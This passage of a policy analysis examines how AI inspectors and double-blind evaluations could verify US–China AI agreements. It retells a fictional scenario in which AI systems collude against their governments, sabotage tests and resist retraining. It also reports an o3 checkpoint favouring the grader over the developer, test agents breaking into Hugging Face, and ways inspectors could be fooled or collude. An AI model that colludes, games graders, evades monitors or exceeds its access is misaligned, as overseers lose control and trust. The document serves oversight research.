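### Collusion between AI systems

A and B might also both be deceived if their AI systems cooperated against the people they were supposed to serve. AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how this might happen. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese systems are far more capable than people and secretly pursue their own aims. In 2029, they propose that a joint successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. They design it together, supposedly to want both countries to flourish, and the replacement takes place under international monitoring. But Consensus-1 carries out a compromise between the two systems' aims, and no rival is left to oppose it.

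In AI 2027's other ending, the American system is loyal but the Chinese one is not. American diplomats ask for the Chinese system's weights to prove that it is disloyal. China suspects a trick and refuses, but agrees to run a set of American tests in its own data centres, using older models. The system passes, but the diplomats suspect that it sabotaged the tests, since it may have been running the data centres' security. The Chinese system then secretly offers the American one a deal. The two systems negotiate a decoy treaty for the public and design Consensus-1 to enforce both the decoy and their real agreement.

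Kokotajlo and his colleagues call the story a best guess and don't recommend either ending. It isn't evidence that any of this will happen. They think a joint treaty AI is impossible today, but expect it to be easy once people know how to make a superintelligence follow a specification, because it could then follow a treaty in the same way. A treaty AI could also make cheating dangerous. If a government broke the deal after 30% of its country's systems had changed over, it would have to fight that 30% as well as its rival.

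An AI inspector would have much less power than Consensus-1, because it could only return one of three answers and would forget what it had read. The systems in the story need a way to enforce their bargain, and Consensus-1 provides one. An inspector without memory or outside contact could not collect a reward or check that another system had kept a promise.

An inspector might also collude without a bargain, simply by being lenient towards systems that resemble it. B's own AI might write much of the code the inspector reads, and could leave persuasive text there. A and B could reduce these risks by choosing an inspector with a different ancestry from the systems it examines. They could also keep the committed records, as Cankaya proposes, and have an unrelated model read them again years later. An older and simpler inspector may be less likely to scheme, but it would miss more because it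 would be less capable than the systems it examines.

The governments in the story also give up the means to correct a mistake. They let AI systems design the treaty AI, and in the second ending the treaty AI's main instruction overrides any later order or retraining. A and B could instead write the inspector's instructions themselves and keep the right to switch it off. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), Kokotajlo's team recommends a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040 and, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, keeps the whole process reversible. But a government that can switch off the inspector could do so to hide a violation, much as Iran removed the IAEA's cameras.

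## Pilots with real developers

In August 2026, Google DeepMind let outside organisations test one of its models inside a protected machine, which kept the model's weights hidden from the testers and their questions hidden from Google. The partners called it the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model. Unlike the laboratory tests, this pilot involved real secrets on both sides. But people approved the code and graded the answers, so no AI system acted as an intermediary.

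### Secret questions for Gemini

An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary online service gives the developer the questions. If these end up in training data, the next model may score well only because it was trained on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the partners' joint technical report, cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. Until now, contracts and systems that don't log the questions have kept outside tests confidential, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

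Google supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the code that runs it. MLCommons, an organisation that maintains AI benchmarks, supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve of its AILuminate safety test. These prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the test using PySyft, software from another nonprofit, OpenMined. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test with its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

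OpenMined's procedure works like this:

1. One side starts a protected machine. It can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side asks the machine for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each side gives the other a mock version of its model or test to practise on.
4. Each side uploads its secrets and its code, blacking out any parts of the code that it doesn't want to show.
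5. A program checks that the blacked-out parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
6. Both sides review and approve the code. The machine then runs it and releases the result to whichever side they have chosen.

In the main test, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted Gemini's answers and had its own staff grade them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, which summarises AVERI's own account, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few numbers. The partners published the method and reported that it had worked, but they released no safety score or other information about how safe Gemini was.

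### Google's place in the chain of trust

A protected machine keeps secrets from the cloud provider only if the provider and the chip maker don't collude. In this pilot the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services signed and checked the attestation, so AVERI's evidence that the agreed software was running came partly from the company it was testing. In principle, Google could have falsely attested that the agreed software was running, without help from the chip makers, Intel and Nvidia.

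AVERI also couldn't inspect all the code. The list of permitted functions works only if the hidden parts are built from open-source functions, and the partners decided that rebuilding Gemini's software this way would take too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. The source code of the machine's operating system is public, but outsiders can't build an identical copy from it because each build requires a private signing key.

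Google DeepMind's announcement is less cautious than the technical report. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Google probably didn't see them, since it had little to gain from stealing a few prompts and a lot to lose if caught. But this conclusion relies on a judgement about Google's motives, as the technical evidence alone doesn't establish it. The technical report is open about the weaknesses, but it isn't an independent assessment, because half of its 30 authors work at Google, including the lead author, who also works at OpenMined.

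A complete list of permitted functions would prevent hidden code from sending the prompts out, but the code could still make the model answer more cautiously than the version customers use. To rule this out, AVERI would need evidence that the two versions were the same. The design by Schnabl and colleagues, for example, checks a model's weights again when someone uses it.

Google risked little, because the weights stayed in its own cloud. The model was also small and no longer new. Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest in its 2.5 family and made it generally available in July 2025. It fitted on a single H100 chip. The largest models need many chips working together, which the partners have not yet tried. The technical report puts the computing overhead below 5%, according to Nvidia's measurements. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main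 obstacles.

### Two earlier trials

The Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups, formed after the 2019 terrorist attacks in New Zealand to combat extremist content online. In 2023 it worked with OpenMined on a remote audit of the French video platform Dailymotion. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data to practise on. The researchers then submitted code to test whether the recommendation algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion approved and ran the code, and the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos.

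The audit showed that outsiders could answer a question about a company's data without seeing the data, and it avoided a long legal review. But Dailymotion, which supplied the data, could have refused the question. Beers and Toner point out that companies had this right in every use of OpenMined's system up to then, and suggest that legislation may be needed to override it.

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) tried running an evaluation that would keep Anthropic's model weights secret from the institute and the institute's questions secret from Anthropic. They used public substitutes for both: GPT-2, an old open model, for the weights and five rows of a public biology dataset for the questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on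 a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this. People spent the rest writing, checking and approving the computation.

The trial's machine was more neutral than the Gemini pilot's. It ran in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation, so neither Anthropic nor the institute had to rely on the other's word. The Gemini pilot involved real secrets but relied on one party's own services. A and B would have real secrets to protect and would need a machine that neither side controls.

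### What the AI did

In all three pilots, the outsiders examined an AI system. The protected machine ran code that people had approved and did not choose what to look for. By contrast, an AI inspector would have to search records whose contents A doesn't know and decide what they mean.

Google has let a model read confidential material inside a protected machine, but for Google's own benefit. sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025), a summary of a Google Research post, describes how this works in Google's Recorder app. If users agree, their phones encrypt transcripts of their recordings and send them to the machine. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, sorts the transcripts into topics such as reminders or business meetings, and Google receives only differentially private totals (ε = 1). Another model in the machine scores the quality of the app's summaries.

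This is useful evidence that a company will put a model in a protected machine to read material its staff shouldn't see. It is weak evidence about inspection, because users have no reason to disguise a shopping reminder as a business meeting. A few mistakes also barely change a total, whereas a single mistake about B's research could change the verdict.

The partners in the Gemini pilot could take a small step towards an AI intermediary by replacing AVERI's graders with a model, so that Gemini's answers would never have to leave the machine. The check on hidden code should suit a language model well, because running one is mostly standard mathematical operations that don't need a network connection. B could therefore get good evidence that an AI inspector wasn't sending its files anywhere.

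### People inside the companies

AVERI could send prompts to Gemini and read the answers, which is the shallowest kind of access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) finds that most outside assessments go no deeper, which can hide how a model produces its answers and where it is vulnerable. AVERI wants auditors to have deeper access. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the institute in January 2026 with a framework of four assurance levels. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes these levels as running from limited to very high, with higher levels requiring more access and a more comprehensive assessment. The Gemini pilot made shallow access more secure, but this access doesn't reach most of what an AI inspector would read.

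A test of the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has also examined saved versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario, a late version chose the grader's preferences over the developer's 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to see the training data and review how developers responded to warning signs, and an AI inspector would need much the same records.

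People have begun to get this kind of access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, then spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But MINT Research reports that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but not why training had produced agents that would do it.

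In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently, and OpenAI promised something similar. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company laptops, desks and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level. Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, from METR's reports, but METR can say publicly if it thinks the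 cuts go too far.

Even at this level, Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models by default. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR's team must also keep its work from METR colleagues, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. An AI intermediary is meant to prevent such leaks, since the parties could erase what it had read before it worked for anyone else.

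An AI could also read more than a human team. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right that they will leave a lot unread. But they can ask an engineer why a document is missing and publish an argument that others can challenge, while an AI inspector limited to three verdicts could do neither.

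In the White House accord of 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document is voluntary, has no penalties, names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they should test. At a later meeting with administration officials, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

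These auditors will have a conflict of interest if the companies they examine both choose and pay them. AVERI refuses money from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Brundage says it took no payment for the Gemini test, and he has suggested that companies could pay for audits without choosing the auditor. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

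### From partners to rivals

Everyone in these pilots wanted them to succeed. If Google had secretly read the prompts, AVERI could have exposed it, and a court could have enforced any contract between them. AVERI could therefore reasonably accept some code it hadn't read. In an agreement between A and B, A would have no court to turn to if B cheated, and B could gain a lasting military advantage from cheating rather than a better test score.

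The Singapore test is the pilot most like an inspection between states, because a government institute examined a foreign company's model on that company's own cloud. But Singapore and the United States are on good terms. The institute also risked only a set of replaceable prompts, whereas B would risk its code and research plans, which it could not make secret again if they leaked.

Google owned the model, supplied the machine and vouched for the software, as B would if the inspection took place in B's data centre on B's terms. A would have to rely on B as AVERI relied on Google, but with much more at stake and much less reason to trust its host. The obvious remedy is a machine that both sides build or check, but none of the pilots tried one.

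The pilots give useful evidence about the work that comes before an inspection. Google's lawyers and security staff agreed to run an outsider's test beside the company's weights, and the partners found a way to approve code that neither side fully disclosed. But friendly organisations needed almost half an hour on a call to approve a small test with nothing secret in it. A and B would have to approve a far larger inspection while each suspected the other of hiding something in the code.

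A better trial would include teams that try to cheat. The partners could pay a separate team to play a dishonest developer who controls the building and the machine, and reward it for reading the prompts or substituting a safer model without AVERI noticing. Another team could play a dishonest evaluator and try to extract the weights. Britain and Norway swapped roles in their warhead exercises for similar reasons. An AI developer could start with an old model, so that a leak would do little harm.

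## Political analysis: would AI inspectors make limits enforceable?

An inspector's "no" doesn't stop a forbidden training run. A has to respond, soon enough and forcefully enough that B would have done better to comply. This takes six steps, and an AI inspector helps much more with some than with others:

| Step | What A needs | What an AI inspector can add |
|---|---|---|
| A clear rule | Agreement with B on what counts as a violation | It can apply a rule about purpose, but can't decide what the governments meant |
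| Known sites | The location of B's chips | Little, because it reads only what B gives it |
| Detection | Evidence that B broke the rule | A lot, if it judges well, because it can read far more than people can |
| Attribution | Evidence of who was responsible | Something, if it can compare the records of several companies |
| Time | A warning before B gains the advantage | A lot, because it can inspect often |
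| A response that hurts | The means and the will to punish B | Almost nothing |

Suppose there is a 70% chance that B's secret project is at a site A knows about, and an 80% chance that the inspector detects a project at such a site. If the inspector detects it, A has a 90% chance of establishing who is responsible and, if it succeeds, a 60% chance of having done so in time. A's leaders then punish B half the time. B's overall risk of punishment is about 15%. A perfect inspector would raise it to 19%, while leaders who always punished violations would raise it to 30%.

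### Rules and evidence

Governments often find it easier to sign a vague rule than a precise one. An AI inspector makes vague rules more tempting, because it will return a verdict on almost any wording. Scher and colleagues, for instance, would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, a category that could cover anything from a new training method to a faster way of moving data between chips. Before signing, A and B could run the inspector on a few hundred projects, invented so that no secrets are at risk, and rewrite the rule wherever they disagreed about the answers.

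Even a precise limit on training runs wouldn't cover every way that AI systems gain abilities. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, the War on the Rocks article on monitoring, that reasoning models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run.

B could also split the work. If the limit is 10²⁴ operations, five companies in three countries could each perform 3 × 10²³ and pass the partly trained model along. A program that checked each company's total would find no violation. It could also compare hashes to check whether one company started from another's final weights, but the companies could defeat this by altering the weights slightly. An AI inspector might still recognise the connection from the code and plans, provided that all three countries let it in.

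A verdict is also poor evidence for persuading anyone else. In 1962, the United States showed the UN Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but after an AI inspection, A would have only a signed one-word verdict. B would be willing to accept the inspection because the details stay secret, but that secrecy would leave A with little to show the allies whose help it needs for sanctions, so they would have to trust the inspector too.

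### Secret data centres

An AI inspector can't read the files of a data centre that nobody has found. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten methods of detecting unauthorised training and data centres, grouped by what each method requires. Some, such as satellite surveillance, need little or no access to the suspected state, others need its permission, and the rest need rules about advanced chips.

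How easily B can hide a site depends on the site's size. The table assumes, as before, that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Hidden chips | Power | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours |

Satellites would probably find the largest site, and the smallest is too slow to matter much. The middle one is the difficult case because it could fit inside an ordinary factory and break the 10²⁴ limit in a month. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand chips would cost about $31 million, which many governments could afford.

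Inspectors would look for hidden chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which they demand access to a suspected site. AI could help analyse satellite images and shipping records, but that is ordinary intelligence work and needs no agreement with B. A sealed inspector could add to this by comparing chip makers' confidential sales records with the chips at declared sites and reporting only how many were missing. It could also search B's declared records for traces of work elsewhere, such as a model whose abilities none of the declared runs explains. This idea is speculative, and a careful cheat would keep the hidden work separate from the declared work.

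### Why detection has to come before the advantage

The condition for deterring a cheat, introduced earlier, can be written as

*d* × *L* > *G*

where *d* is the chance that A detects the violation and punishes it, *L* is what the penalty costs B, and *G* is B's expected gain from cheating. This assumes that B keeps the gain even if A catches it. If A catches B early enough to stop the project, B loses the gain as well, and the condition becomes

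*d* × *L* > (1 − *d*) × *G*

With a penalty of 100, the required chance of detection and punishment is:

| B's expected gain | If B keeps the gain | If A stops the project in time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 17% |
| 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 150 | Impossible | 60% |
| 1,000 | Impossible | 91% |
| 10,000 | Impossible | 99% |

Once the gain exceeds the penalty, late detection can't deter B even if it is certain. The last two rows could represent a lasting lead in AI. B doesn't need to be confident of getting one, because a 5% chance of a lead worth 10,000 has an expected value of 500, five times the penalty. Shulman and Armstrong warned that the penalty might also shrink, because B could be strong enough to withstand it. If the penalty fell to zero, B would lose nothing by trying, so only certain detection could deter it.

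Suppose B's project takes twelve months and A's response takes six months to have an effect. A inspects every three months and has a 50% chance of detecting the project each time. A then has a 94% chance of detecting the project before it ends, but only a 75% chance of doing so in the first six months, when the response can still work. Monthly inspections would raise that 75% to 98%. But if better algorithms shortened the project to seven months, A would have to detect it in the first month, with a single inspection, and its chance of detecting the project in time would fall to 50%.

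One of the better arguments for an AI inspector is that it can stay in the building and run every month, or every day, at little extra cost, which a team of human experts can't do. As with sampling, though, repeated inspections achieve little if B has found a disguise that the model doesn't detect.

Daley writes that a system which detects a run only after B has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenges. A strict limit would also allow more time for detection. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁷ operations, 100,000 hidden chips would take 289 days to train it but would pass the limit of 10²⁴ within hours. However, if the number of operations needed halved every year, it would fall to about 10²⁴ in ten years. Scher and colleagues would slow this decline by also restricting research on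 algorithms. Checking compliance with that restriction would require the kind of judgement an AI inspector might supply.

A still needs a penalty that would hurt B. Daley suggests steps such as more intensive inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. But A can't threaten B with a penalty it already imposes. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips again on 16 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy, as it tried to develop its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A threat to cut off American chips is therefore weaker than it would have been a few years ago.

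Some penalties could be automatic. For example, B's licences to buy chips could expire every three months unless the inspector had returned a "yes". A's leaders would not need to make a new decision under pressure from companies that trade with B. But false alarms would also trigger the penalty, and there could be many of them, judging by the earlier arithmetic.

### How much access, and at what price

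Researchers disagree more about what states would have to give up for verification than about whether it is possible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. It thinks they could already verify agreements to pool resources, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules about data centres. It is unsure whether, even then, they could verify an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies.

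These conclusions rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, algorithms may improve rapidly, armies and spies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work too. The conclusions are therefore fairly robust to technical setbacks, but less so to political ones, because they depend on somebody making the five years of effort.

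Scher and colleagues, by contrast, think their much stricter agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. The two assessments differ mainly because Scher and colleagues are willing to risk more secrets. Under their MIRI draft, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips from the start, and less intrusive hardware for checking the chips' use would come later. The group accepts that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead, because it thinks a race to superintelligence is more dangerous. It also acknowledges that the political will doesn't exist. An AI inspector could narrow the gap between the two approaches if it gave A useful access to B's records while exposing fewer of B's secrets.

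Lawfare has published an optimistic version of this argument, in which privacy-preserving computation lets the United States and China check each other's compliance without revealing the underlying data. Daley thinks such optimism overlooks a cycle in which one state's fear of exposure leaves the other uncertain, and that uncertainty leads to demands that make the first state more afraid. Better AI also exposes more, so a stronger monitor could make agreement harder, which fits the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

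Daley's historical example is cavity decoupling, a way to muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Opponents of a test ban used the most alarming assumptions, while supporters emphasised how difficult and risky cheating this way would be. An AI inspector would provide plenty of material for a similar dispute, since every published trick that fooled it would become an argument against the treaty. The example shows that the cycle can happen, but we can't tell from it how strong the cycle would be for AI.

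Joint testing could keep such arguments closer to the evidence. Daley proposes agreed assumptions about how a cheat would behave, disclosed funding and independent replication, while keeping the most sensitive methods secret. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on similar work before governments used its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI developers would build many generations of models in that time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests shortening the wait by building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps once leaders want to.

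Daley also considers a less ambitious bargain, in which both sides keep developing AI but warn each other about large training runs. This seems more achievable than a cap because neither side has to give up the technology, though not if one side expects a permanent lead.

Some critics reject limits altogether, as Dodge and Hochberg do in their July 2026 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. According to an analysis on the website of NIPP, the American institute that published the paper, arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over chips, factories, energy and talent. This is a good objection to a treaty that only counts chips. It has less force against an inspector that judges what the chips are for, but such an inspector would have to look into much more of a country's ordinary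 commercial life.

### Views from China

Dong Ting (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that China and the United States need not rebuild trust before they cooperate, and should first build the means of verification, as the Cold War powers did. She wants tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptographic proofs that protect weights and data. Verification has to be continuous because models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test.

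She also explains why each side finds the other's assurances inadequate. Beijing can't see tests based on American companies' closed models as independent of those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a safety pledge without outside checks. If she is right, China would be unlikely to accept an inspector that an American company had built and kept closed, however accurate it was. Dong calls for joint design but expects disputes over where to draw red lines and where the test data come from. Her article is one scholar's opinion and doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

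Researchers from both countries have also started to work on the question together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues examine how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that the other side can check. They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat the three as complementary. Oversight presumably means auditors or officials with a right to look, proof means cryptographic or mathematical evidence, and infrastructure means monitoring built into chips and data centres. An AI inspector would depend on all three, because A would need a right of access, proof that the agreed model ran, and hardware that recorded what B's chips had done. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more testing involving governments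 and industry.

### Agents that refuse to break the treaty

A and B could also try to prevent violations by building the treaty into the AI systems that do the work. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes agents that follow their users' instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. If an official in B told such an agent to run a banned experiment, it would refuse. A wouldn't need to see the instruction or respond to it, which would avoid the problem of late detection.

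The article calls this a "self-executing" commitment, but A would still have to know that B was using only these agents. Attestation couldn't show that B had no unrestricted copy in a secret data centre, so the hardest part of verification would remain. B could also split a banned project into innocent-looking tasks and give each to a different agent, or have people do the forbidden part. Using people would become less attractive as AI took over more of the research, because human researchers would be much slower.

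Agents would also have to interpret the treaty. The article considers having them apply the general rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or special rules backed by an arbitration body. It also argues that international law should hold states responsible for what their agents do, which would make it harder for B to blame a violation on a machine. The article concentrates on agents that states deploy and leaves those of private companies for later, but companies do much of the research that an AI treaty would restrict. Treaty-following agents would therefore work better alongside an inspector than in place of one.

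### Surveillance at home

Tools for monitoring AI could also help a government watch its own people. If the inspector samples users' requests to AI models, B's companies have to keep a record of those requests. The filter on the verdict limits what A learns, but it doesn't stop B's government from reading the records. B could also run a second copy of the inspector and use it to find users who criticise the government instead of those who plan banned research.

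Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course is riskier. The danger also depends on where the monitoring takes place. The agreement might add little in a state that already reads its citizens' messages, but it could give a state whose law forbids this both the tools and an excuse to do it.

A and B could reduce the risk by limiting inspections to training and research inside large developers, so that the inspector never sees customers' requests, but they could then no longer detect forbidden uses of approved models. The limit on unmonitored chips involves a similar choice. A threshold of 16 chips could cover university laboratories and small companies, and the police would have far more premises to check than with a threshold of 10,000.

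### When courts can enforce the rules

Companies in the same country can make enforceable promises more easily than rival states can. Suppose two American developers agree not to release a model until an outside auditor has tested it. If one could gain $2 billion by releasing early and the penalty was $10 billion, a greater than 20% chance of being caught and punished would deter it. A court could also order the company to hand over records and its engineers to testify. An AI inspector's warning would only have to justify a closer look, so even a fairly unreliable inspector could be useful.

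The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the EU, the United States and China already have laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI safety. Developers also have to report on their systems, but the board doesn't regard self-reporting as a substitute for outside checks. An AI inspector could help regulators by reading the internal records behind those reports. Embedded evaluators already do some of this work on a smaller scale.

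Agreements between companies don't bind foreign competitors, and rivals who agree to slow down may break competition law unless a government approves. A government may also be reluctant to punish a company whose success it considers to be in the national interest.

States would also have to rely on companies and regulators to carry out a treaty. *Local detours on a narrow path* questions whether Chinese regulators always have enough independence, power or incentive to enforce national law, let alone a treaty. But it describes civilian nuclear power as a promising precedent, because IAEA inspectors work in China alongside Chinese authorities. If an AI inspector found a violation at one of B's companies, A would have to decide whether B's government had ordered it, tolerated it or known nothing about it. Prompt punishment by B's regulator would be some evidence of good faith, though B could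 also sacrifice a company to protect a state project.

### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Official talks have not come close to an agreement that an AI inspector could check. A round in Geneva in 2024 made no meaningful progress, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. AI safety talks were one of the main results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that disputes over intentions, access and verification could easily disrupt them.

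China and the United States held the first round of their AI dialogue in September as part of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (quoted in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

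Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no details of their content or timing. Bessent said both leaders also wanted a human involved in any major military operation. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue.

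None of these reports mentions a way to verify what the leaders agreed. The closest subject on the agenda was testing. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The pledge about military operations would be especially hard to check because it concerns weapons and command systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects verification in that area to remain limited even after five years of work. In the same Straits Times article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

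An AI intermediary could start with a more modest task in the incident channel. Suppose an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Washington would want to prove that nobody had ordered the attack, but it wouldn't want to hand over the company's logs. A jointly approved model could read them in a sealed machine and report whether it had found such an order. Both governments might want a credible answer, because a misunderstanding could endanger them both. China would still have to worry that the company had removed any incriminating records, so the logs would need commitments made before the incident.

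In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need laws requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and an agreement on when to notify each other. He thinks the channel could remain useful in a crisis, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.
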